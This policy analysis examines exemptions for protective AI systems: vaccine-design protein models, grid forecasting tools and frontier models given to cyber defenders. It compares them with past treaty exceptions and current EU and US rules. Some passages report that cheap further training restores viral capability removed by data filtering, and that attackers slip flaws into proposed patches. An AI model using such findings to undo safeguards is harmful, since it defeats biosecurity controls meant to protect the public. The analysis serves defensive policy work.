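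Biological models are far below any such threshold. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained protein models with up to 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). By a rough calculation from their figures, training the largest cost under $20,000. A huge weather model, by contrast, might cross the threshold without endangering anyone. Testing directly for dangerous abilities would be better, but Maiwald and colleagues note that no benchmark yet connects biological models' scores to actual biological risk.

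Under a rule based on the user, regulators accept that the system is dangerous and restrict who gets it. Bernardi and colleagues recall that Meta gave its Llama model to researchers on request in 2023, and that someone leaked it online within a week. Developers can reduce the risk of leaks by keeping the model on their own servers, where they can also monitor users and withdraw access. Vetted users may still make mistakes or defeat the safeguards. Sandberg reports that the American military resented the locks on nuclear weapons, delayed fitting them for years, and may have deliberately set the codes to a row of zeros. Governments may also exempt their armed forces from the rules. Buterin expects this, although he considers militaries the most likely source of an AI catastrophe.

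Vetting also tends to favour organisations that are already well defended. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes under-resourced bodies with old computer systems, which face stronger attackers but can't adopt AI defences. It adds that access to frontier AI is becoming part of national cyber defence and that suppliers can revoke that access. The power to cut off careless users is therefore also a risk to responsible users that depend on the model, such as hospitals.

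### Leaving dangerous data out of biological models

Some developers try to keep dangerous capabilities out of a model by limiting what it is trained on. Protein and genome models are trained on large collections of biological sequences, much as chatbots are trained on text. If developers remove certain viruses from the collection, the model should remain useful for most biology but perform poorly on those viruses. The developers of Evo 2 and ESM3-open did this. They published the models for anyone to download, so they couldn't rely on monitoring users.

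Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, tested the method by training models of five sizes, with and without viral proteins, and comparing them on tasks such as predicting how a mutation affects a protein. The larger models trained without viral data did clearly worse on viral proteins than those trained with it, and about as well on other proteins. The separation also improved with model size. On the mutation task, increasing model size improved the filtered models only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones on viral proteins, but 99% as much on other proteins.

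Maiwald and colleagues then trained the filtered models on the missing data. This restored almost all of the lost performance, for less than $80 of computing even with the largest model. The cost rose with model size, so it might become an obstacle for much larger models. The estimate leaves out the cost of finding suitable data, but most of the relevant data is public. They trained each model only once and used a model family that is relatively weak on viruses. They measured skill at prediction, which falls short of the ability to cause an outbreak.

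*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) had already reported similar weaknesses in Evo 2. After brief further training on close relatives of an excluded virus, the model could handle that virus too. With more distant relatives, it improved only partly in one test and not significantly in another. Maiwald and colleagues also found that a model has to learn about a family of viruses mostly from data on that family. They conclude that leaving out data isn't a robust safeguard by itself and that controlling access to the models or the data may be necessary. Controls on data would be most effective for information that scientists haven't yet published.

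The method has a more basic problem in case A, because a model that designs vaccines against viruses needs to understand viruses. Removing data on viruses would make the exemption safer, but the model would lose much of the ability that justifies exempting it. Bernardi and colleagues describe the same tradeoff in chatbots, where deleting knowledge of virology might hinder terrorists but also students and scientists.

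A newer technique may suit case A better. During training, developers confine the dangerous knowledge to a small part of the model, which they can then delete. Maiwald and colleagues point out that this can produce two versions, a complete one for trusted users and a reduced one for everyone else. The approach still depends on trusted users keeping the complete version secure.

### When the same tool helps defence more than attack

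A protective tool can be worth having even if attackers can use it too, as long as defenders gain more from it. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) defines the offence-defence balance by comparing how much each side must invest to win. Both sides use much the same abilities. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), which argues for giving defenders better access to AI, pairs each hacking skill with a defensive one, such as avoiding detection with detecting intruders. The balance therefore depends mostly on what each side can do with the results.

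For software, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued in 2019 that growing investment by both sides tends to favour attackers at first and defenders later. A simple calculation shows why, and what could prevent the later stage. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, each side finds any given flaw with probability p, and defenders repair a share r of the flaws they find. If the two sides search independently, the average number of flaws that attackers know about and can still use is:

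100 × p × (1 − r × p)

| Share of flaws found | Usable flaws if defenders repair everything they find | Usable flaws if they repair 12% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% by each side | 16 | 20 |
| 50% by each side | 25 | 47 |
| 90% by each side | 9 | 80 |
| 20% by attackers, 90% by defenders | 2 | 18 |

If defenders repair every flaw they find, improving a tool that both sides use helps attackers until each side finds half of the flaws, and after that it helps defenders. If defenders repair half or fewer of the flaws they find, every improvement helps attackers. The 12% column uses the share of the flaws Anthropic reported that open-source maintainers had repaired by November. At that rate, even giving the tool only to defenders achieves little. The model understates the value of each repair, because both sides tend to find the easy flaws first.

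Automatic repair could change the result. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* describes a US government competition in which AI found 77% of the flaws that organisers had planted in 54 million lines of code, and patched 61%. That is about four repairs for every five flaws found, enough to put defenders ahead in the calculation. But outside a competition, maintainers have to check each patch and maintain the patched code afterwards. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* cites research on attackers who hide new flaws inside proposed repairs. The attack cost about a thousandth as much as the defence, and automated checks caught only around 62% of the attempts.

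Finding a flaw is also only one step in an attack. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* notes that attackers usually have to take several actions, each of which gives defenders a chance to notice them. It concludes that nobody yet knows how AI will change the balance between attackers and defenders.

The balance looks worse for defenders in biology. *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* reports that an August 2025 RAND Corporation study found that biology favours the attacker. A software fix can reach millions of computers within days, whereas a vaccine needs trials, factories and people willing to take it. An attacker has to succeed only once. A tool that speeds up design removes more of the work for an attacker who already has laboratory skills, which most of the novices in Hong and colleagues' trial lacked.

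Protection that doesn't involve design avoids much of this problem. Monitoring sewage and filtering indoor air work against many pathogens, and attackers can learn very little from either. Screening DNA orders is nearly as safe, as long as attackers can't use the screening software to test their own orders in advance. A regulator could exempt AI for these uses without deciding whether vaccine design helps defenders more than attackers.

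Unlike the other defenders, grid operators own the equipment and can act on a warning within minutes. A better forecast of demand helps them a lot but is almost useless to a saboteur. A model that ranks power lines by how much damage their failure would do could help an operator decide what to reinforce, but an attacker could use the same ranking to choose targets. The model needs detailed data about the network, however, so the operator can keep both the data and the model in its own control centre.

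### Whether exempt work speeds up general AI

Even a harmless exempt system could undermine a limit if work on it gave companies methods, chips or staff that helped them build more general models.

So far, methods have moved mainly from general AI research to biology. The protein models that Maiwald and colleagues trained learn by filling in hidden parts of a sequence, a technique researchers had already used for text. Work on protein models could also yield methods for general AI, such as a cheaper way to train any large model. A regulator can't rule this out, but such improvements are more likely to come from general AI research, which is a much larger field.

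Chips are easier to control. The largest protein model in the study needed roughly 4,700 hours on a single Nvidia H100, a common AI chip. A data centre with 100,000 of them could do that work in about three minutes. An exemption for case A could therefore cap computing power at a level high enough for the vaccine researchers but too low to train a frontier model. Without a cap, a company could buy chips for biology during a pause and switch them to general AI when the pause ended.

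Exempt projects might draw engineers away from frontier laboratories during a pause, or they might let those laboratories keep their teams together until it ended.

Case C is much harder to contain. A model finds and repairs flaws by understanding code, and AI companies use the same ability to build their next models. Any training that made case C better at defence would probably also speed up AI research, which Amodei and the signatories of the July letter want to pace. Letting defenders use an existing model speeds up that research less, though their fees and feedback still help the model's developer.

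Companies would push to widen any exemption. Buterin observes, as encouragement, that the tools that help people survive are closely related to those that help them thrive. This is also a warning for regulators, because a company could describe many ordinary medical or software security products as protective.

### How separable the three cases are

Separating a system from general AI is a different problem from keeping it away from people who would misuse it, and case A shows the difference most clearly. The table lists the systems from most to least separable.

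| System | Separable from general AI? | Separable from misuse? | Boundary that has to hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case B, forecasting | Yes | Yes | Domain |
| Case B, finding weak points in the grid | Yes | Partly | User: the operator keeps the model and the data |
| Case A | Yes, with a ceiling on computing | Only partly, because it needs viral data | User: vetted laboratories, with the model on secure servers |
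| Case C, access to an existing model | No | Only partly | User: vetted defenders, under monitoring |
| Case C, training a new model | No | Only partly | None of the four, since the limit exists to stop the training itself |

Developers could try to move case C up the table by building a smaller model for security work alone, one that finds flaws but can't exploit them. That would be difficult, because the working test cases that eliminated most of Mozilla's false alarms are often the first step towards an attack. A model that couldn't write them would be safer to share, but it would send maintainers more false reports.

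## How have other precautionary regimes treated protective exceptions?

No technical boundary fully separates the vaccine model (case A) or the defenders' frontier model (case C) from misuse, so the safety of an exemption for either would depend on its conditions and the people enforcing them. Six earlier regimes restricted something dangerous, such as enhanced viruses, nuclear explosions or ozone-depleting chemicals, but made an exception for protective or otherwise valuable uses. Some of these exceptions shrank to almost nothing. One gave cover to a vast biological weapons programme, and nobody ever used another.

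### The pause on gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger abilities. Some virologists use it to learn which mutations might let an animal virus spread among people. In October 2014, after accidents in federal laboratories, the U.S. Government (2014) stopped releasing new funds for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or more transmissible through the air. It wanted time to weigh the experiments' risks and benefits and compare them with safer approaches.

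The exception, set out in one footnote, allowed the head of the agency that funded the research to let it continue on finding that it was "urgently necessary to protect the public health or national security". The U.S. Government (2014) explained the procedure a month later in answers to common questions. A scientist contacted the official in charge of the grant. If the agency's staff thought the work might qualify, they passed the request to the agency's head, who had to put the finding in writing. The applicant had to show urgency but didn't have to show that no safer method would do. Although the agency had already chosen to pay for the work, nobody outside it had to agree to the exception.

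Officials used the exception often. The Congressional Research Service (2025) counts 18 affected projects, of which seven later received exemptions. Francis Collins, who led the National Institutes of Health (NIH), gave the New York Times higher figures of 21 projects and ten exceptions, all for work on flu or MERS, according to Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over*. By these counts, officials exempted between about two-fifths and a half of the projects. The public record is too incomplete to settle the count. The Congressional Research Service's longer report, *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025), could not establish with certainty which projects officials had ultimately paused.

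The pause also stopped work it was never meant to cover. Stacey Schultz-Cherry, a flu researcher, told the government's biosecurity advisers that NIH had ordered her to stop projects that included surveillance of circulating flu viruses (KPBS, 2014). A MERS researcher complained that the pause had come at potentially the worst time, because a dozen new cases had appeared in recent weeks. One official replied that waivers were available. Under the November answers, surveillance should continue unless it involved making viruses more dangerous, so Schultz-Cherry's surveillance work had needed a clearer definition of what the pause covered more than a waiver.

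Officials had planned to finish within a year, but NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* did not come out until 19 December 2017, more than three years after the pause began. For most of that time, an exception designed for a short interruption was the only way to continue the affected work.

The rules that replaced the pause required reviewers to apply eight criteria, including that no equally effective, less risky method could answer the scientific question. CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* reports that the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, a longstanding critic of these experiments, saw a flaw in this test. An applicant who asks whether one particular strain can easily evolve to spread between ferrets will always pass, because only the dangerous experiment can answer that question with certainty.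 Lipsitch also thought the question wasn't very useful, since every strain in nature is different. An applicant for case A could pass the same way by asking for the best way to run a certain kind of model. A regulator would learn more by asking whether there is a safer way to protect people from the disease.

It is still unclear how much protection the research provided. The US Government Accountability Office's *High Risk Research* (2026) found no broad agreement that gain-of-function research of concern had led directly to vaccines or treatments, though the research had advanced knowledge of how pathogens infect people and spread. The report also found that the health department told other federal bodies how many higher-risk projects it supported and how it reduced the risks, but didn't share this more widely.

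President Trump restricted the field again in May 2025. The White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) ordered guidance on suspending federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research". It required agency heads to report any exception to the White House science office for review, so someone other than the funder would look at each one. But it set no standard for applicants to meet, and the reviewers were part of the same administration. NIH suspended projects the following month. According to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, 40 projects remain suspended, and about half of them concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

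A permanent policy followed in July 2026. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars agencies from funding research that meets the definition of dangerous gain-of-function. Projects that might meet it go to a single independent body, whose members must have no conflicts of interest and which must publish a yearly report on its recommendations. The body should normally decide within 90 days. Agency heads can ask for a decision within 30 days if the benefits exceed the risks and the work either responds to a declared emergency or is critical to national security. As written, this provision speeds up the review but doesn't let an agency fund research that falls under the ban.

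The critics disagree about which way the policy errs. Lipsitch thinks it could be too lax or too strict, because it is so uncertain how officials will apply it, while the immunologist Gigi Gronvall thinks it is meant to discourage all infectious disease research, according to 虎嗅网. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports similar fears that it will weaken preparation for outbreaks.

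Both the 2014 pause and the 2026 policy leave most computational research unrestricted. The 2026 policy doesn't prohibit purely computational work, including software that designs novel biological agents, unless it involves certain foreign countries, institutions or individuals. The rules apply once a proposal includes making a dangerous design in the laboratory. A researcher could therefore train the vaccine model in case A without an exception, but might need a review before testing some of its designs.

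### Field research on geoengineering

At Nagoya in October 2010, the countries that belong to the Convention on Biological Diversity agreed to discourage any climate-related geoengineering that might affect biodiversity until there was an adequate scientific basis for it. They exempted "small scale scientific research studies that would be conducted in a controlled setting", provided the studies were "justified by the need to gather specific scientific data" and had a prior assessment of their possible effects on the environment.

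The decision invites governments to meet these conditions but doesn't require them to. It doesn't define "small scale", and each country decides who carries out the assessment and who approves the study. The decision created no register, so nobody knows how many experiments have relied on the exception. The United States, where much of the research happens, has never joined the convention.

The decision did not stop careless experiments, and it gave careful ones little protection. In 2012 a private company spread about 100 tonnes of iron compounds in the Pacific off western Canada, hoping to feed plankton, revive salmon stocks and sell carbon credits. The experiment was neither small nor controlled, and Canadian officials learned the details only afterwards. A Harvard team planned to release at most a few kilograms of material from a balloon over Sweden, and set up an advisory committee to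 review the plan. In 2021 the team called off the first flight, which would only have tested the equipment, after the Saami Council and environmental groups objected. The team could not cite an approval under the exception, because no authority existed to issue one.

### Biological agents kept for protection

The Biological Weapons Convention, which countries began signing in 1972, contains the broadest exception of the six. Article I bars countries from developing, producing or keeping biological agents in types and quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". The drafters needed such an exception because a laboratory can't test an anthrax vaccine without anthrax. The same article has no protective exception for weapons and delivery equipment.

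The Biological Weapons Convention makes an exception for protective work, and each government decides for itself what counts as protective and how much material it needs. It doesn't need approval or have to show anything to anyone, and the convention provides for no inspections. A country that suspects another of a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

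The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its weapons programme. Around 1973 it set up Biopreparat, which presented itself as a civilian organisation making vaccines and other medicines. Some of its institutes did make them, but others developed plague, smallpox and anthrax as weapons. The whole programme employed tens of thousands of people. Vaccine research let the weapons institutes justify holding the pathogens, buying the equipment and recruiting the scientists.

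In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and foreign governments couldn't disprove this without access to the site. Defectors, beginning with Vladimir Pasechnik in 1989, revealed the Soviet biological weapons programme. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak.

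The limit on quantities might have exposed the deception if anyone had been able to check it. Ken Alibek, who had run a plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, later said that it could have produced about 300 tonnes of anthrax in a wartime run, far more than any vaccine programme needs. An inspector could have inferred from the size of the fermentation tanks that the plant was not built for vaccines, without seeing any Soviet plans.

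Members of the Biological Weapons Convention agreed in 1986 to exchange information every year, and from 1991 this included details of their biodefence programmes. Many still submit nothing. Negotiations on inspections collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. That September the New York Times revealed that the CIA had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb, and that another agency had assembled a small germ factory from commercial parts. American officials said both projects were defensive, intended to help them understand what an enemy might do. That may well have been true, but other countries had no way to confirm it.

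### Peaceful nuclear explosions

In the 1960s engineers in the United States and the Soviet Union hoped to use nuclear explosions to dig canals and free trapped gas. Article V of the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty therefore promised countries without nuclear weapons the "potential benefits from any peaceful applications of nuclear explosions", subject to international observation and suitable international procedures. As a safeguard, the treaty forbids these countries to acquire any nuclear explosive, whatever its purpose, so a nuclear-armed country would have had to keep control of the device and set it off for them.

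No country ever received a peaceful nuclear explosion under Article V. The International Atomic Energy Agency worked on procedures during the 1970s, but interest faded as the costs and the radioactive contamination became clearer. The American programme ended in the 1970s after 27 tests. The Soviet Union set off more than 100 peaceful explosions on its own territory, at least one of which was plainly protective. In 1966 engineers used a nuclear explosion to seal a gas well in Uzbekistan that had been burning out of control for almost three years.

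The idea of peaceful nuclear explosions caused harm outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 18 May 1974 India, which had never signed the treaty, tested a nuclear device in the Rajasthan desert and called it a peaceful nuclear explosion. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied on the understanding that India would use it peacefully. Canada had warned India in 1971 that it would not regard any nuclear explosion as peaceful, but India didn't accept this interpretation. In 1997 Raja Ramanna, one of the scientists who had led the project, said openly that the device had been a bomb.

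Article V's conditions never applied to India, so this case doesn't show that they failed. But as long as the treaty treated peaceful explosions as legitimate, India could call a weapon test a peaceful explosion. Outsiders had no way to check that description, since a device that can dig a canal can also destroy a city. After the test, Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India, and the main exporters of nuclear technology formed a group to tighten their rules.

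Negotiators did not carry the exception for peaceful explosions into the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which prohibits "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion". China had insisted on allowing peaceful explosions until that June. As a concession, a member may ask a review conference to consider allowing them, but approval requires consensus and an amendment that rules out any military benefit. Although the treaty has not entered into force, the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty agreed in 2000 to interpret Article V in the light of the ban.

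### DDT against malaria

DDT kills mosquitoes, but it also persists for years in soil and animals. The Stockholm Convention of 2001, which bans or restricts certain long-lasting pollutants, requires countries to stop making and using DDT except to control insects that spread disease. A country that wants to use this exception must notify the convention's secretariat to join a public register. It must also follow the World Health Organization's guidelines, and it may use DDT only when "locally safe, effective and affordable alternatives are not available".

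The government judges this last condition itself and needs no one's approval. It must then report every three years on how much DDT it has used, under what conditions, and how this fits its plans for fighting the disease. At least as often, all the members review whether DDT is still needed, with advice from the World Health Organization. The exception has no expiry date and no limit on quantity.

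South Africa's experience with DDT shows that a protective exception can be valuable. The province of KwaZulu-Natal stopped spraying DDT in 1996 and switched to another class of insecticide. A mosquito species resistant to the replacement returned, and malaria cases rose several-fold. The province went back to DDT in 2000, and cases fell sharply. It also introduced a better malaria drug at about the same time, so the decline wasn't due to DDT alone.

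Worldwide use of DDT fell by about 30% between 2001 and 2014, and India accounted for most of what remained. Progress was slow partly because some countries had few affordable alternatives. Still, the exception remained tied to disease control, and countries gave it up when mosquitoes became resistant to DDT or when bed nets and other insecticides worked better. Some farmers have reportedly used DDT meant for malaria control on their crops, which a register of governments can't prevent.

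### Essential and critical uses of ozone-depleting chemicals

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, has the most demanding procedure. In 1992 its members decided that a use of a banned substance would count as essential only if it was "necessary for the health, safety or is critical for the functioning of society" and there was no feasible alternative acceptable for health and the environment. Even for essential uses, members would allow new production only if the user had taken every economically feasible step to reduce use and emissions, and existing or recycled stocks could not meet the need.

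A government had to nominate each use and state how many tonnes it wanted. An international panel of technical experts examined the nomination and often recommended a smaller amount. The member governments then decided on the nomination together, and their decision applied to a particular year. A government that still needed the substance after that year had to apply again.

Halons, gases used to put out fires in aircraft and computer rooms, were an early test of protective exceptions under the Montreal Protocol. Fire protection saves lives, and several governments asked to keep producing halons after the 1994 deadline. In 1993 the treaty's members refused because users could draw on halons recycled from existing equipment, and aircraft kept their fire protection without new production.

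The main essential use was in asthma inhalers, which relied on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) to propel the medicine. Wealthy countries needed exemptions once their bans took effect in 1996, and developing countries once theirs did in 2010. Growers who used the pesticide methyl bromide could apply for a separate exemption for critical uses. They had to show that losing the pesticide would significantly disrupt a market and that they had no feasible alternative. The limits on methyl bromide don't cover fumigating goods to stop pests from crossing borders, known as quarantine and pre-shipment use.

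| Exception | Approval | Amount at first | Amount later |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs in inhalers, after the developing countries' ban | By tonnage, for a particular year | About 2,400 tonnes authorised for 2010 | About 450 tonnes for 2014, 180 for 2015 and none for 2016 |
| Methyl bromide, critical uses | By tonnage, for a particular year | About 16,000 tonnes authorised for 2005 in developed countries | Under 100 tonnes a year worldwide by the early 2020s |
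| Methyl bromide, quarantine and pre-shipment | None needed | Roughly 10,000 tonnes used a year around 2000 | Still roughly 10,000 tonnes a year two decades later |

The last two rows both cover methyl bromide under the same treaty. Use under the exception that had to be renewed almost disappeared, while use under the automatic exception hardly changed. The difference in procedure doesn't fully explain this, because importing countries often require fumigation with methyl bromide, which makes it harder to replace in quarantine than in strawberry fields. But quarantine users also had less reason to look for a replacement, since nobody was going to reduce their allowance.

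Ending an exception can hurt the people it protected. When American regulators took CFC inhalers for the common asthma drug albuterol off the market at the end of 2008, patients had to switch from cheap generic inhalers to patented ones that cost considerably more. An alternative existed, as the rule required, but some patients found it harder to afford.

### Which conditions went with restraint

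The table compares the conditions in each regime as they applied to the exception.

| Exception | Who decided | No safer alternative | Limited quantity | Reporting | Expiry | Outside review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain-of-function, 2014 pause | Head of the funding agency | Not required | No | No public record of each decision | Only when the pause ended | No |
| Biological agents for protection | Each country | Not required | Yes, but with no figure | Only from 1986, and often ignored | No | No |
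| Peaceful nuclear explosions, Article V | Nuclear powers, under international procedures | Not required | Device stays with the supplier | International observers | No | Planned but never used |
| DDT for disease control | Each country | Required | No | Every three years | No, but regular review of the need | Advice from the World Health Organization |
| Essential and critical uses | All members together | Required | Yes, in tonnes | Yearly | Yes, for each approval | Yes, by technical experts |
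| Small-scale geoengineering research | Each country | Not required | "Small scale", undefined | No | No | Prior assessment, by nobody in particular |

The exceptions under the Montreal Protocol shrank the most and had every condition in the table. Expiry probably mattered most, because users had to reapply and show that they still needed the exception. Otherwise, someone else would have had to notice that it had outlived its purpose and persuade the others to end it. Expiry also gave manufacturers a reason to expect that sales of the old product would end, and so to invest in a new one. The test of alternatives did less by itself. Countries that use DDT face such a test too, but they apply it to themselves, and their use has fallen more slowly.

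Reporting was useful when people could act on what they learned. Quarantine users of methyl bromide must report their consumption, but this has done little to reduce it. In biology, reports came too late and nobody could verify them.

In both abuses, the government claiming a protective or peaceful purpose was also the only judge of that purpose. Neither India in 1974 nor the Soviet Union faced a fixed limit, a prior review or an inspection. Such conditions might not have stopped them. The Soviet Union had decided to break the convention and would probably have refused inspectors or deceived them. But inspections could have made the deception harder and given other countries evidence years before the first defector arrived.

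Six regimes are also too few to prove that any condition causes restraint. The Montreal Protocol had other advantages, since a handful of companies made most of the chemicals and could also sell the substitutes, and no army wanted CFCs. Many governments now badly want frontier AI for their own security, and they may not accept a yearly review by their rivals.

The gain-of-function pause points to the opposite failure, in which an exception does too little. Surveillance stopped by mistake, and a pause meant to last one year lasted three. A deadline for the regulator, like the 30 days in the 2026 policy, would protect applicants with an urgent need, as would ending the limit automatically unless officials renewed it.

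### How far software resembles chemicals and explosives

Tonnage was a good measure for CFCs because each canister could be used once. A single copy of an AI model can serve one hospital or a million users, and its owner can copy it for almost nothing. A limit on the number of copies would therefore do little to restrict its use. Regulators could limit computing time or the number of approved users instead, but only while the model stays on servers that the developer or another accountable body controls. Once someone downloads the model, an expiry date has no effect on that copy.

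Biological agents are a closer comparison, because a laboratory can grow a large stock from a tiny sample. The record of the Biological Weapons Convention makes them a worrying precedent. But a stolen pathogen still needs skilled handling and can die in storage, whereas a stolen copy of a model works as well as the original.

Violations of the older regimes often left physical traces. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. Later measurements showed that much of the increase came from eastern China, and emissions fell after the discovery. Seismometers can detect an underground nuclear test. Inspectors can also find the large data centre needed to train a frontier model, but nobody can tell from outside whether a user is asking a model to repair software or to attack it.

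Software is easier to supervise than DDT in one respect. A health ministry can't watch every worker who sprays the pesticide, but a developer that runs a model on its own servers can record every request and cut off a user within minutes. This resembles Article V of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which a country would have received the benefits of a peaceful nuclear explosion without holding the device. Both arrangements are weak in that everyone else has to trust the supplier. Under the Montreal Protocol, by contrast, outside experts checked the applicant's figures.

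The rule about existing stocks also carries over well. Members refused new halons because existing stocks were enough. In case C, the same rule would let defenders use an existing frontier model, but train a stronger one only if they could show that existing models were inadequate. A model doesn't run out as a stock of halons does, so only stronger attackers or flaws that existing models can't find would justify training a new one.

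Exemptions for AI would need a faster timetable. Under the Montreal Protocol, governments usually applied for an exemption a year or more before they needed the substance, and DDT is reviewed every three years. Frontier models change faster than that, as Mozilla's sudden jump in repairs with Mythos Preview showed. If a frontier model's exemption were reviewed only every three years, it could outlast both the need for it and the assessment that justified it. An application that took a year could leave defenders waiting for a tool that attackers already had. Vaccine models and grid forecasters change more slowly, so a yearly review might be enough for cases A and B.

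## What do current and proposed AI rules say about protective systems?

AI law contains few bans like those in the treaties on ozone and persistent pollutants, which prohibited substances but made exceptions for protective uses. In late 2026, neither the European Union nor the United States requires a licence to train a frontier model, so most protective systems need no exemption. Proposals to slow or prohibit frontier AI would change this, but differ in how they would treat the vaccine model (case A), the grid system (case B) and the frontier model for vetted defenders (case C).

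### Grid systems under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sorts AI systems by the harm they could do. Companies that supply a high-risk system must control its risks, document how it works and make sure people can oversee it. Before they sell it, they must complete a conformity assessment to show that it meets these requirements. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties to test for serious risks and reduce them.

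Under the AI Act, a protective purpose can make a system high-risk. The high-risk category includes AI that serves as a safety component in the supply of electricity, water, gas or heating. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the current definition of a safety component, which covers one whose purpose is "to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety". People come to rely on such a system and may die if it fails, so the Act treats its protective purpose as a reason for more scrutiny rather than an exemption.

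The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of examples linked to draft guidelines, applies the definition to electricity grids.

| What the AI does | High-risk? | The Commission's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts demand | No | Other systems handle the core safety functions |
| Warns the control centre of a likely outage | No | It is one precaution among several, and the grid can run safely without it |
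| Forecasts imbalances, for example every 15 minutes | No | It has no direct link to potential harm, though an error could affect the grid's stability |
| Watches the network for cyberattacks | No | It serves only cybersecurity and works independently of the equipment that runs the grid |
| Detects anomalies to support decisions on load, stability or shutdown | Yes | Those functions are critical |

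The strict rules wouldn't apply to most of case B, since it forecasts demand and warns engineers of faults. But the boundary is hard to apply. The Commission also says an anomaly detector isn't high-risk if a human operator checks its findings, yet engineers might use the same program for decisions about shutting down. The Commission's examples don't include a system that plans how to reconnect customers in sequence after a blackout. If engineers couldn't restart the grid safely without it, it would probably be high-risk.

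The AI Act is more lenient towards digital defence. An explanatory passage in the Act, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure*, says that components intended solely for cybersecurity don't count as safety components. The draft guidelines keep this distinction, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*. A power company could search its software for flaws with case C without making the model high-risk on this ground. If the model also disconnected part of the grid when it found an intruder, it would no longer serve cybersecurity alone.

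In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus. The amendment excludes systems that serve only non-safety purposes, such as convenience or performance. Because the provider states a system's purpose, a company might describe a safety tool as a way to improve performance. The amendment limits this by including any system whose failure would endanger health and safety, however the provider describes it.

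The Omnibus also postponed the duties for grid systems and other listed high-risk uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. A system already on the market by then is exempt unless its design changes significantly, although providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private grid operator that installs case B in 2027 might therefore never have to meet the high-risk requirements, regardless of how much protection the system provides.

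### The emergency exception in the AI Act

Article 46 comes closest to an exemption for protective systems. A national authority may let a company sell or use a specific high-risk system before the conformity assessment is complete. The reason must be exceptional and concern public security or the protection of life and health, the environment, or key industrial and infrastructural assets. The permission covers only that country and lasts for a limited period while the assessment continues.

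The authority must tell the Commission and the other member states when it grants permission, and they have 15 days to object. If nobody does, the permission stands. Otherwise the Commission consults the country and the company, then decides. In an emergency, police or civil protection authorities may use a system first and apply for permission during or after its use. If the authority refuses, they must stop at once and discard everything the system produced.

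These are strong safeguards, but the permission achieves little because the authority can grant it only after concluding that the system meets the AI Act's substantive requirements. If a grid system would save lives but falls short on record-keeping, a company still can't legally use it.

The exception is even less useful for grid systems, because the AI Act normally lets their providers carry out the conformity assessment themselves. Using Article 46 might be slower than the normal procedure, since the provider would have to persuade a public authority of something it could otherwise certify alone.

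### Research and national security

The vaccine model in case A probably falls outside the AI Act. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes grid components but not vaccine design. The Act also excludes systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research, as well as most research and testing before a system reaches the market.

The research exclusion doesn't require the work to be protective or safe, so it would also apply to a model for studying how viruses become more dangerous, as long as researchers used the model only for science. Laws on pathogens may restrict what those researchers do in a laboratory, but the AI Act contains no check on the misuse that makes case A controversial.

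The AI Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is an army or a private contractor. An army could use a frontier model to protect its own networks under this exclusion, but if a hospital used the same system, the purpose would no longer be exclusively military and the exclusion would not apply. This is the Act's broadest and least supervised exemption. It has no time limit, reporting duty or requirement to consider a safer alternative, and the Act leaves national security to each government.

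### The American order of June 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order on AI and cybersecurity, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directs officials to create a classified test of how well AI models can attack and defend computers. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

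Developers may voluntarily provide such a model to the government for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The government and the developer choose these partners together, so that defenders of critical infrastructure receive the model early. The order states that nothing in this part authorises a compulsory licence for AI models. It therefore contains no limit from which case C would need an exemption, but it is meant to give defenders the strongest models first.

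The order also tells officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate. Vetting often leaves out organisations like these. The order gave officials 30 days to set up a clearing house for software flaws. The clearing house, called Gold Eagle, followed in July.

The order does not affect Cases A and B. It applies to models according to their cyber capability, and small models built for one task are below the required level for now (R&D World, 2026). A model that could help someone design a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not count as a covered frontier model.

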